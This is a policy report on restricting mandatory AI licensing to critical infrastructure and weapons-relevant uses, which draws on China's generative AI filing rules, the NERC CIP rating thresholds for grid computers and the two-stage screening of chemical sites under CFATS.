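# Limiting Mandatory AI Approval to Critical Infrastructure and Weapons-Relevant Uses

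## What pre-deployment approval is and how it could be limited

Pre-deployment approval, which policy writers also call licensing, is a legal requirement to get a regulator's permission before releasing a system or putting it into use. Aircraft and prescription drugs have needed it for decades, and since 2023 researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have supported it for artificial intelligence. Their proposals differ mostly in what they cover, and some include every sufficiently powerful model. A narrower kind would require approval only for AI used in critical infrastructure or for weapons-relevant purposes. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and chemical plants whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. Weapons-relevant use means AI inside a weapon, or AI that helps someone make or use a chemical, biological,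 nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon. Chatbots, photo editors and other ordinary consumer products would need no permission.

It is unclear whether legislators can draw that line, or whether it would hold. The same model may help a child with homework and suggest pump settings to a water engineer. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that government checkpoints tend to expand even when they begin as narrow precautions.

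The case for requiring approval before deployment draws a good deal on the history of medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), begins with a drug disaster. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

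Critics doubt that the lesson carries over to AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a government licence that depends on them, and they warn that simply copying the FDA model would suit the risks of frontier AI poorly. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours more money for government testing in partnership with developers. Requiring licences only for critical infrastructure and weapons-relevant uses is partly an attempt to meet such objections, since it would reserve the strictest tool for uses that risk the worst outcomes.

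### Approval and the lighter duties around it

Governments have several instruments weaker than approval, and the rules for driving illustrate the differences. Approval is like a driving test, which a learner must pass before driving alone. Notification only requires telling the authorities something, as when a driver who moves house must give the licensing office the new address but doesn't need its permission to move. Registration puts a car and its owner on an official list and gives the car a number plate, without judging whether the owner chose well. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for new cars, the manufacturer declares that a model meets the federal safety standards, and no official approves the design before sale. After-the-fact enforcement, such as a speeding fine, penalises drivers once they have broken a rule but doesn't require them to get permission for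 each journey.

Unlike other kinds of regulation, a true approval rule keeps a product off the market if the regulator does nothing. The American drug law of 1938 was a hybrid, because a drug could be sold unless the FDA refused it within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 gave the FDA 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

A scheme's official name is a poor guide to whether it requires approval before deployment. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared two systems that are both called registers. British central government bodies must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use, but no regulator reviews the record, and a missing record does not stop deployment. In 2022, two police forces recorded a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before deployment.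 By 2025 they had not added the assessment, and the fact that the tool was on hold was reported only in other sources. In China, a public AI service cannot lawfully operate without a filing number, so Pi and colleagues class the Chinese register as pre-market approval.

Legislators can also combine these instruments, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests for voluntary certification, penalties and licences. The paper says self-regulation alone is probably not enough for frontier models, though it can lay the groundwork for formal rules. A limited licensing scheme would almost certainly combine instruments too, requiring approval for whatever falls within its scope and applying lighter measures, or none, to the rest.

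### The AI supply chain

Bringing AI into a physical plant usually involves several organizations. A water utility, for example, might use an assistant that reads sensor data and recommends chlorine doses. A software company builds the assistant on a developer's general-purpose model, which can do many unrelated tasks and has no single intended use. The utility, as the operator, buys and installs the assistant and decides whether an engineer must confirm each recommendation. The final part of the chain is the pumps, valves and dosing equipment, along with their operational technology, which is the computers and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

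A licence could attach at any of these points. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer should need authorisation before training any model above a large computing threshold. Before deploying the model, the developer would have to run experiments showing that it met the regulator's requirements, and deployment would be subject to stated conditions. A legislature could instead license the dosing assistant as a product, as health regulators do with medical devices. It could require the utility to get permission before connecting any AI to its dosing controls. Or it could add a condition to the plant's operating permit, for example that no software may move a chlorine dose outside fixed limits, whatever model it uses.

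The choice affects both the regulator's workload and what an application can reveal. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and *Certified Safe* treats the small number of models as a reason to license at that stage. But a developer who is still training a model cannot describe every valve it may later help to control. Although the utility can describe its own valves, there are many utilities, and a small one cannot examine the inside of a model. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, similarly distinguishes regulating AI applications within a country, which is already under way and broadly feasible, from regulating development at the global frontier, where structural constraints weaken governments' usual tools.

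### Four possible triggers

The point of attachment settles who must apply. A separate choice, the trigger, settles when they must, and there are four main candidates.

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. The United States uses one to select models for voluntary government review, without requiring a licence. Under an executive order of June 2026, classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators who cannot measure capability directly may use training computation as a proxy, as *Certified Safe* does.

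An intended-use trigger depends on the purpose for which someone supplies or deploys the system. The dosing assistant would need approval, but the same model would not need it to draft the utility's newsletter. This matches ordinary intuitions about risk, but it relies on the applicant to state the purpose honestly and stick to it.

An asset trigger makes approval depend on what an AI system can access. A rule might cover any AI connected to the controls of a water plant that serves more than 100,000 people, regardless of how the vendor describes the software.

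An identity trigger depends on who the company or user is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The trigger can also depend on the buyer, as when a seller needs a licence to supply a named foreign buyer with goods that anyone else may buy freely.

Different triggers suit critical infrastructure and weapons-relevant uses. A faulty dosing assistant can harm a water plant only if it is connected to that plant, so an asset trigger fits well and the operator can hold the licence. A general-purpose model can help with a weapon through an ordinary chat window, without a connection to any asset, and the person asking has a strong reason to hide the purpose. A regulator who wants to prevent that harm before release has to look at the model's capability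 or its developer, which moves regulation back up the supply chain towards the products that the boundary was supposed to leave free.

### What covering all consumer products involves

China's permission requirement covers consumer products generally, at least for generative AI. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define that phrase, but Pi and colleagues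 found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones.

A provider with its own model must complete a full filing with China's internet regulator, while a product that calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. The full filing began as a duty to report after launch but now works as permission to launch. The provider submits a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the provider also gives officials test accounts, and that officials may send the model back for several rounds of adjustment. One lawyer said that a provider cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again.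 Some companies may spend a long time repeating this process.

The benchmark for the review is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of every listed risk. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. Only the last two, inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, relate to sensitive services such as critical infrastructure and automatic control.

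No entry on the list mentions help with weapons. An earlier version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to watch for models that could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the warning was in a chapter that the safety assessment did not have to cover. Approval rules that apply to many products may therefore still leave out some dangers.

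The standard also covers models that run on a customer's device. It requires activation through official channels, a module that screens output against a keyword library, and safety logs that the provider or user can retrieve. It is uncertain how closely officials check any of this. Pi and colleagues could not observe the verification, and they question whether regulators have the capacity for it.

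The number of generative AI services filed in China has grown quickly. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives official totals of 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts it at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications on the lighter local register. Full filings averaged about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

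City officials in Beijing have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In 2024, when the national total of filings was still below 200, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the thorough review to high-risk models. Even a government with no objection in principle to licensing consumer AI therefore had a practical reason to consider requiring review for fewer models.

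### Three tests for a boundary

Any such boundary should cover the dangerous cases and exempt the harmless ones. An outsider, such as an inspector, a customer or a court, should also be able to check which side of it a system is on.

Dangerous uses can involve AI systems that legislators have overlooked. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that what a rule regulates may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. They cite an experiment in which a drug-discovery model took under six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The model was much smaller than a chatbot's, so a licensing requirement for large general-purpose models would not have covered it.

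Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would also cover a great many harmless ones. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its own scheme has a form of this problem, because a model trained with a lot of computation may still be safe.

Coverage is easiest to check under a bright-line rule, which relies on a fixed, verifiable number or fact and leaves no room for case-by-case judgement. Such a rule could use the number of people a water plant serves, but not the result of a classified cyber test, which people without a clearance can't verify. However, fixed numbers are also the easiest to stay just below, and they may have little to do with danger, so a rule that is easy to check can still miss dangerous systems.

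China's rule is fairly easy to check because anyone can see whether a service is open to the public, and a released application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. But its coverage is almost the reverse of what protecting infrastructure would require. A company that offers the public a storytelling app has to file or register, while a power company that builds a model only for its own control room does not have to file under these measures.

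## How the grid rules decide which systems are covered

Since 2008, American electricity regulation has used an asset trigger for cybersecurity, meaning that the rules cover a computer because of the equipment it can affect. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is not a government agency, writes these rules, known as the NERC CIP standards. They are mandatory and cover the cyber and physical security of the North American high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards for the United States, and can send a draft back or order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject.

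FERC approves the standards but not individual computers, so a utility doesn't need permission under them to switch on a new control system. The standards are still a useful model for a limited AI licence, because they have to separate covered computers from uncovered ones at well over a thousand companies, and NERC has changed the method for doing so more than once.

A company first checks whether its equipment belongs to the high-voltage grid and whether its role puts it on NERC's register. It then identifies which of its computers could disturb the grid within 15 minutes and rates them mainly by the size of the equipment they serve.

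### The legal limit and the 100-kilovolt line

Congress set the outer limit of coverage in 2005, in section 215 of the Federal Power Act. The section covers the "bulk-power system," which consists of the facilities and control systems needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, and the electricity from power plants that the network needs to stay reliable. It excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage wires that bring power to homes and shops. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt. Elsewhere, all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system must comply with the federal standards, and states may regulate the safety and reliability of electric service in ways that don't conflict with them.

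Engineers can disagree about what is "necessary" for operating a network. NERC calls the equipment it covers the "bulk electric system," and its regional bodies once had discretion over what that included. FERC's *Order No. 773*, issued in 2012, ended that discretion and set a bright line at 100 kilovolts.

NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)* contains the current wording, which FERC approved in 2014. It starts with all transmission equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or higher and all power sources connected at that voltage, then applies lists of inclusions and exclusions. A generator connected at that voltage counts if its capacity exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to the megawatt), or if the whole plant exceeds 75 MVA. A wind or solar farm made of many small units counts if their combined capacity exceeds 75 MVA. Blackstart generators, which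 can help restart a dead grid, count at any size if they are in the transmission operator's restoration plan.

The definition excludes equipment that reaches 100 kilovolts but only serves local customers. It leaves out radial lines, which connect to the grid at a single point and feed only customers. It also leaves out local networks with several connections to the grid, provided that they operate below 300 kilovolts, contain little generation, are not part of a major transfer path and only take power in. A company near the edge of the definition therefore has to show which way its power flows, as well as its voltage. NERC can also add or remove individual items through an exceptions process.

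### From companies to computers

NERC registers companies by function, such as owning a power plant or operating transmission lines. FERC (2026) reported about 1,673 registered US entities as of June 2025. The register lists companies rather than their assets, so it shows who must apply the rest of the test but not which machines are covered.

Coverage depends on whether a device is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for bulk electric system). FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the definition. A programmable device qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment whose failure would affect the reliable operation of the grid. The 15 minutes start when the device should have worked or when it worked wrongly. Having backup equipment doesn't exempt a device. Companies group these devices into BES Cyber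 Systems, and the ratings apply to those systems.

The 15-minute limit is a stand-in for real-time operation and is unrelated to how fast a company detects an attack. NERC expected it to cover the systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid remotely, the automatic protection on transmission lines, and generator controls. It expected the limit to exclude systems that collect data for engineering analysis or maintenance schedules. NERC had earlier given a computer controlling a power plant's coal supply as an example of an excluded device. The plant cannot run without coal, but losing the supply would not affect the grid immediately.

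Some companies called the limit arbitrary. The Indiana utility NIPSCO asked whether it should study the loss of each computer or go by the facility the computer served. FERC accepted the definition but ordered NERC to survey what the limit left out. NERC acknowledged that whether a particular device meets the definition depends on how the company uses it. Although the number is fixed, applying it takes more judgement than any other part of the test, and it would be the hard part to apply to AI tools that only advise a control room.

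### High, medium and low ratings

The company then rates each system under Attachment 1 of the CIP-002 standard. FERC approved the newest version, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, in March 2026, and it should take effect in 2028. It keeps the thresholds now in force for power plants and substations.

| Rating | Site | Main numerical test |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centre of a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area | Any size |
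| High | Control centre of a balancing authority, which matches supply to demand | 3,000 megawatts or more of generation |
| High | Control centre for transmission | Controls at least one 500-kilovolt facility or medium-rated substation |
| High | Control centre for generation | Controls at least one plant of 1,500 megawatts or more |
| Medium | Power plant | 1,500 megawatts or more at one location, counting only certain shared systems |
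| Medium | Transmission facility | 500 kilovolts or higher |
| Medium | Substation at 200 to 499 kilovolts | More than 3,000 points, and links to at least three other stations |
| Medium | Automatic system for cutting off customers to save the grid | 300 megawatts or more under common control |
| Medium | Other control centres for generation or balancing | 1,500 megawatts or more in total |
| Medium | Other control centres for transmission | More than 6,000 points, under the new version |
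| Low | Remaining covered sites | No minimum beyond the definition of the bulk electric system |

The megawatt totals for plants and balancing authorities count generation within a single interconnection, an area in which the whole grid runs in step.

The points measure how much high-voltage transmission meets at a substation. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300. Lines below 200 kilovolts score nothing. Lines of 500 kilovolts or more also score nothing, because a facility at that voltage is already rated medium.

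A few criteria depend on engineering studies instead of fixed numbers. A plant of any size gets a medium rating if a planner designates it as necessary to avoid serious harm to the grid in the longer term. When FERC considered an earlier form of this criterion in 2012, grid operators complained that owners could not challenge the planners' findings. FERC refused to require an appeals process, because planners make those findings under other standards, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

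A system's rating greatly affects what a company must do to protect it. For higher-rated systems, the 2013 standards required staff training, background checks, recovery plans and the removal of a departing employee's access within 24 hours. For low-rated systems, they required only that a company put written security policies into effect on four topics. A company still has to identify each site that contains a low-rated system, but it doesn't have to list the systems themselves.

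### A substation and two power plants

Suppose a substation has two 345-kilovolt lines and one 230-kilovolt line, each connecting it to a different station. Its score is 2 × 1,300 + 700 = 3,300 points and it connects to three other stations, so the systems that control it get a medium rating. Without the 230-kilovolt line, it would have 2,600 points and connect to only two stations, and the rating would normally be low.

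Four 230-kilovolt lines to four different stations score 2,800, which is also too low. Three 345-kilovolt lines score 3,900, but if two of them run to the same station, the substation has only two neighbours, which is too few. Adding ten 138-kilovolt lines would not change any of these results.

A power plant with three 550-megawatt units has a total capacity of 1,650 megawatts, which is above the threshold, but this criterion covers only shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, affect units adding up to at least 1,500 megawatts. A control network that could trip all three units gets a medium rating, while one that reaches only two can affect 1,100 megawatts and gets a low rating. If each unit has separate controls, the plant may have no medium-rated systems.

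A second plant has two 700-megawatt units, for a total of 1,400 megawatts, so even a system that could shut down the whole plant gets a low rating unless one of the study-based criteria applies. That system can remove more power from the grid than the two-unit network at the larger plant, but both get the same rating.

### Why fixed thresholds replaced company lists

The first version of CIP-002, which had no such numbers, required each company to devise a "risk-based assessment", use it to list its critical assets, and then identify the computers essential to those assets. Only those computers had to meet the other standards.

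In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. He reported in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante 2009) that only 31 percent of separate companies had named at least one critical asset, and 23 percent at least one critical cyber asset. He did not find those totals surprising in themselves, because most of the smaller companies owned nothing of high priority. The figures for companies with important equipment were more worrying. Only 29 percent of generation owners and operators had named a critical asset, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had. In two groups of companies from the rollout schedule, 73 percent apparently had none, and NERC planned to examine whether that could be true.

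In the letter, Assante attributed part of the problem to engineering habit. Planners design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so few assets look critical to them. An attacker, however, can misuse many devices at once and from a distance. Assante suspected that some companies had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested starting with everything on the list and removing only what a company could show to be harmless. Companies also had a reason to keep their lists short, since every entry brought new duties, though Assante did not accuse anyone of acting on it.

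FERC (2009) called the results "of significant concern" and noted that it had already told NERC to arrange outside review of the lists. NERC went further and replaced the company assessments with 17 uniform criteria, including the 1,500-megawatt test.

FERC approved the change in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012). It found that the companies' own methods generally did not identify critical assets adequately, and that common criteria would be clearer and more consistent. The change would raise the number of control centres on the critical list from 425 to 553, which is 74 percent of all control centres.

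Two utilities opposed approval. Hydro-Québec objected that voltage and megawatts don't measure how much an asset matters to reliability, and suggested keeping company assessments alongside the fixed criteria. NV Energy, in Nevada, gave the example of its 500-kilovolt radial lines, which it considered not essential to the wider grid.

FERC replied that NERC had a technical basis for its numbers. NERC had derived the 1,500 megawatts from the largest reserves that grid operators hold against a sudden loss of supply. NERC estimated that the threshold would cover about 146 generators, with 29 percent of the country's installed capacity. That is a reasonable argument for a threshold of roughly that size, but it doesn't show that a 1,400-megawatt plant is safe to leave out.

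Version 4 never took effect, because in 2013 FERC let companies move straight from version 3 to version 5. Version 5 kept numerical thresholds but used them to assign ratings, and every BES Cyber System was rated at least low. Some commenters worried that the low category would extend federal authority too far. FERC answered that the standards would still not cover equipment outside the definition of the bulk electric system.

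Companies still classify their own systems, and a senior manager must approve the result at least every 15 months, but an auditor can now repeat most of the calculations.

NERC has continued to adjust the numbers. CIP-002-8 introduces the 6,000-point test for transmission control centres, under which lines of 100 to 199 kilovolts score 250 points each. A centre that controls 24 such lines scores exactly 6,000 and keeps its low rating, but a 25th would make it medium. If the total is below 12,000, a company may leave out lines in a local network that exports very little power.

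NERC supported the threshold with a field test of 22 companies on both sides of the 6,000-point line. None of them showed a serious enough effect on the grid, across a range of simulated conditions, to justify a medium rating. The test is good evidence for leaving the smaller centres in the low category, but it does little to show that the line should be at exactly 6,000.

A related change to the definition of a control centre settles a dispute over whether ability or authority to operate equipment is what counts. A transmission owner now has a control centre if it is able to operate equipment at two or more locations remotely, whether or not it has the authority to do so. FERC expects the paperwork for the whole revision to take two hours at 1,573 companies and four hours at another 100. Rules of this kind take little time to apply once companies have the necessary data.

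### Operators on both sides of the line

A factory with its own generator is a common example of a dual-use operator, an organisation with some equipment that the standards cover and some that they don't. The definition of the bulk electric system excludes a generator on the customer's side of the meter if it supplies the grid with no more than 75 MVA after the factory's own use, and if the factory has suitable arrangements for backup power. A 120-MVA generator at a factory that uses 60 MVA is therefore outside the definition. If the factory closed a production line and began to supply 90 MVA to the grid, the definition would cover the generator, even though the generator and its software had not changed.

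The rules divide local distribution companies' equipment in a similar way. Most of it is exempt, but an automatic system that can cut off 300 megawatts of customer demand to protect the grid may be covered. If it is, the company's other local equipment remains exempt.

The email and billing computers on a utility's office network don't meet the 15-minute test, but they may share cables or staff with the control room. The standards therefore require an "electronic security perimeter" with guarded points of entry around higher-rated control systems that are on a network. An ordinary computer placed inside the perimeter is subject to many of the same requirements as the control systems there, so utilities have a reason to keep office machines out.

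Some devices and communication links still cross the perimeter. A maintenance laptop that connects for 30 days or less is not a BES Cyber Asset. FERC agreed in 2013 that treating all such devices as BES Cyber Assets would be too burdensome, but ordered NERC to write separate protections for them. CIP-002 also exempts communication links between separate perimeters, and FERC ordered further work on protecting those networks.

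Software and cloud vendors are harder to regulate. Section 215 applies to users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, and a company that only sells software to a utility is ordinarily none of these. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, therefore places the duty on utilities, which must plan for security risks when they buy products and services for high- and medium-rated systems. The plan must cover matters such as how a vendor will report security incidents and how the utility will check that an update is genuine. But utilities need not reopen existing contracts, and CIP-013 does not hold them responsible if a vendor breaks its promises.

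If an AI licence worked the same way, each utility would have to negotiate with the developer of a frontier model, and a small utility would have little influence. The regulator would also have no direct power over the developer, the only company that could fix a fault for every customer at once.

Cloud computing weakens another assumption behind the existing standards, which FERC has explained were designed for hardware and software installed and protected on site. With virtualization, one physical server can run several virtual computers, perhaps one for a control system and another for an office application, so a boundary around the physical machine no longer separates covered software from other software.

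FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards and four new and 18 revised definitions to deal with this. They take effect in 2028, about two years after the order's own effective date of 26 May 2026 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before they do.

FERC was uneasy about the phrase "per system capability", which appears in several of the new requirements. It allows a company to exempt itself from a requirement that its system cannot meet. That would bring back a little of the discretion that the fixed thresholds removed.

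### Where the thresholds are weak

Owners who stay just below a threshold sometimes improve security. If the owner of the 1,650-megawatt plant separates the controls of its three units to avoid a medium rating, an attacker can no longer stop all of them through one system. Other responses are less welcome, such as building a slightly smaller plant or closing one that the grid needs. A company seems unlikely to reroute a transmission line just to avoid 700 points, but compliance costs could matter more to a generator that barely makes a profit.

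In 2012 MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, warned that owners might withdraw essential generators before planners could designate them. FERC replied that it would consider letting owners recover the extra costs through their rates.

Blackstart generators show how this worry can affect the rules. The 2012 criteria would have put every blackstart generator in a restoration plan on the critical list, but the 2013 version gave them a low rating. ITC, a transmission company, argued for a medium rating and complained that NERC had chosen the low one because it feared owners would withdraw the generators from the market to avoid compliance costs. FERC accepted NERC's approach but said it might return to the question. Regulators deciding which AI systems need a licence would probably face the same threat from operators who could stop offering a service.

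Low-rated systems can also matter a great deal in combination. If one company runs two 1,400-megawatt plants from a single control centre, that centre gets a medium rating because the combined 2,800 megawatts exceeds 1,500. If two companies run the plants separately, the numerical criteria don't add them together, even if both use the same vendor's software and a flaw in it could stop both plants. Assante warned about this kind of simultaneous failure in 2009. In a separate rule, FERC (2026) added controls for low-rated systems, including authentication of remote users, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack through many of them, but it left all of them in the low category.

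Finally, the rating depends on the equipment, not on what the software can do. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework instead rates computer systems by the harm from losing their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, told FERC in 2013 that it would favour moving to that approach if companies applied it properly. NERC defended the use of facility size as familiar to the industry, easy to measure and directly related to the effect on the grid, and FERC agreed.

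The choice is awkward for AI because a simple protective device at a 500-kilovolt substation can get a medium rating, while a general-purpose model that controls both units at the 1,400-megawatt plant gets a low one. Replacing old control software with a far more capable model would not change the rating at either site.

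## How the chemical and water rules decide which sites are covered

The main American rules on chemical security, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), started from the chemicals a site kept, whereas the grid rules start from the equipment a computer can affect. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) enforced CFATS from 2007 until Congress let its authority expire in July 2023. The rules reached well beyond chemical plants, because farms, universities, hospitals and food factories also keep dangerous chemicals for ordinary purposes.

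DHS decided which chemical sites to cover in two steps. Any site with enough of a listed chemical had to fill in a form, and DHS then picked out the small share that posed a high risk. Water utilities were exempt, although many store chlorine, and their separate rules are much looser.

### The list and its thresholds

DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) lists 322 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity and a rule on how concentrated it must be to count. DHS sorted them by whether an attacker might release the chemical on site, steal it for use elsewhere, or commit sabotage by mixing it with something as common as water.

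| Hazard | What DHS feared | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Release, toxic | A poisonous cloud spreading beyond the site | 500 to 20,000 pounds |
| Release, flammable | A vapour cloud that explodes | 10,000 pounds |
| Release, explosive | Detonation on the site | 5,000 pounds |
| Theft, chemical weapons | A weapons agent, or an ingredient that is easy to turn into one | 100 grams in total for the agents and their immediate ingredients; 2.2 or 220 pounds for the rest |
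| Theft, poisonous gas | A gas that works as a weapon without further processing | 15 to 500 pounds |
| Theft, explosives | An explosive or a bomb ingredient | 100 to 400 pounds |
| Sabotage | A chemical that gives off poisonous gas in water | Any shipment that must carry a hazard placard |

The rules also recognised chemicals whose loss would damage the economy or the work of government, but DHS did not list any for that reason in the 2007 appendix.

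One chemical can have several thresholds. A site had to report chlorine if it held 2,500 pounds in total, because of the release hazard, or 500 pounds in cylinders, tank cars and other packaging that a thief could move. Chlorine in a tank car parked at a factory could count towards both totals, but it didn't count towards the release total while the car was still attached to the locomotive that brought it, because it was then in transit.

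Most of the release thresholds came from an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for preventing accidents. DHS first proposed to set its own at 75 percent of EPA's, then accepted EPA's figures but counted quantities differently. EPA counts the quantity in a single process, because its worst-case scenario is an accident that empties the largest vessel. DHS added up the whole site, because attackers could open several vessels at once. A plant with three separate processes, each containing 6,000 pounds of a flammable gas, is therefore below EPA's threshold of 10,000 pounds, but its total of 18,000 pounds was well above DHS's. Assante had warned electricity companies about this kind of simultaneous attack.

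Sites counted toxic and flammable chemicals in mixtures differently. If a toxic chemical made up at least 1 percent of a mixture, the site counted only the chemical's weight, so 500 pounds of a liquid containing 5 percent acrolein counted as 25 pounds. If a mixture contained a flammable chemical and had the highest flammability rating, the site counted the weight of the whole mixture, so 500 pounds containing 5 percent pentane counted as 500 pounds. If the rating was lower, the site usually counted nothing.

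The minimum concentration could matter as much as the quantity. DHS proposed to count hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach that bomb-makers also use, at concentrations of 30 percent or more. Companies asked for 52 percent, the figure in the federal accident rules. DHS settled on 35 percent after consulting the FBI, because a solution too weak to be a serious accident risk can still be useful to a bomb-maker. A threshold taken from a law with a different purpose can therefore be wrong even if its science is sound.

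The draft list had been far broader. Commenters counted 105 of the 331 chemicals that a site would have had to report in "any amount". One was phosphorus, and a glass of milk contains about 230 milligrams of it. DHS replaced all of these entries, nearly all with specific quantities.

It also dropped acetone and urea, two cheap and very common bomb ingredients. The National Research Council had argued that controls on them were unnecessary if the government limited access to concentrated hydrogen peroxide and nitric acid, which bomb-makers also need and fewer people buy. Legislators could apply the same reasoning to AI. Where a dangerous project needs both a common tool and a scarce one, they could require a license only for the scarce one.

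### From the form to a risk tier

The *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, still online in the eCFR (the electronic Code of Federal Regulations), gave a site 60 days from reaching any threshold to file an online survey called a Top-Screen. The owner reported the site's location and the type, quantity and storage of its chemicals, and a company officer or someone an officer chose had to vouch for the answers. DHS could also order a site to file even if it held no listed chemicals. If a site did not file, DHS could presume it was high-risk and eventually fine it or order it to stop operating.

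Filing did not by itself bring a site under the security standards. DHS used the answers to estimate how much harm an attack on the site could do, and told most owners that they had no further duties. It provisionally placed the other sites in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the most dangerous, and gave their owners 90 days to submit a vulnerability assessment. The assessment identified the site's critical equipment, the threats to it and the existing protection. DHS then confirmed the tier, changed it or released the site. Only sites with a final tier had to write a security plan and get DHS to approve it.

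In January 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 sites with a final place in Tier 1, 406 in Tier 2, 1,040 in Tier 3 and 1,932 in Tier 4 (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2013). About 90 percent of these sites had a tier because of the risk of theft. The risk of a chemical release, such as a cloud from a ruptured tank, accounted for only part of the other 10 percent.

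A site's classification could change. Sites in the top two tiers had to file a new Top-Screen two years after DHS approved their plans, and the others after three years. Any covered site that materially changed its operations had 60 days to file again and could ask DHS to reconsider its status. CISA, the DHS agency that later ran the programme, lists the usual reasons sites left it in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*: the site got rid of the chemical, kept less of it, switched to a weaker solution, closed or changed owners. The first three made the site safer, which was the purpose of the rules. Some commenters in 2007 had feared that companies would switch to more dangerous chemicals that weren't listed, and DHS answered that it could add chemicals to the list later.

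### What the two-stage design achieved

By June 2023 more than 45,000 sites had filed more than 108,000 Top-Screens, and CFATS covered 3,242 of those sites, or about 7 percent.

That figure compares the sites covered in one month with every site that had filed since 2007, including those that had since closed or sold their chemicals. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) provides a better measure. DHS had just reassessed 29,195 sites with a new method and designated 3,500 of them (12 percent) as high-risk. By either measure, DHS released the great majority of sites that met the bright-line test.

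DHS could use a crude list because crossing a threshold only required a site to fill in a form. A threshold of 500 pounds of chlorine applies equally to a warehouse in a city and one in a desert. If crossing it had led directly to fences, guards and background checks, DHS would have had to set it high enough to spare the desert warehouse, and would have missed some dangerous sites. Instead, DHS could set it low and then use other facts, such as the number of people nearby, to decide which sites needed guards.

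The owner's part was also much easier to check than under the first version of the grid rules, which let each electricity company decide which of its assets were critical. A chemical site only had to weigh and count its chemicals, and an inspector could repeat the count. DHS then judged the danger.

The design also kept coverage fairly stable. CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics* for November 2020 shows that more than 43,000 sites had filed and 3,281 were covered. Over the next two and a half years, about 2,000 more sites filed, but the number covered fell slightly.

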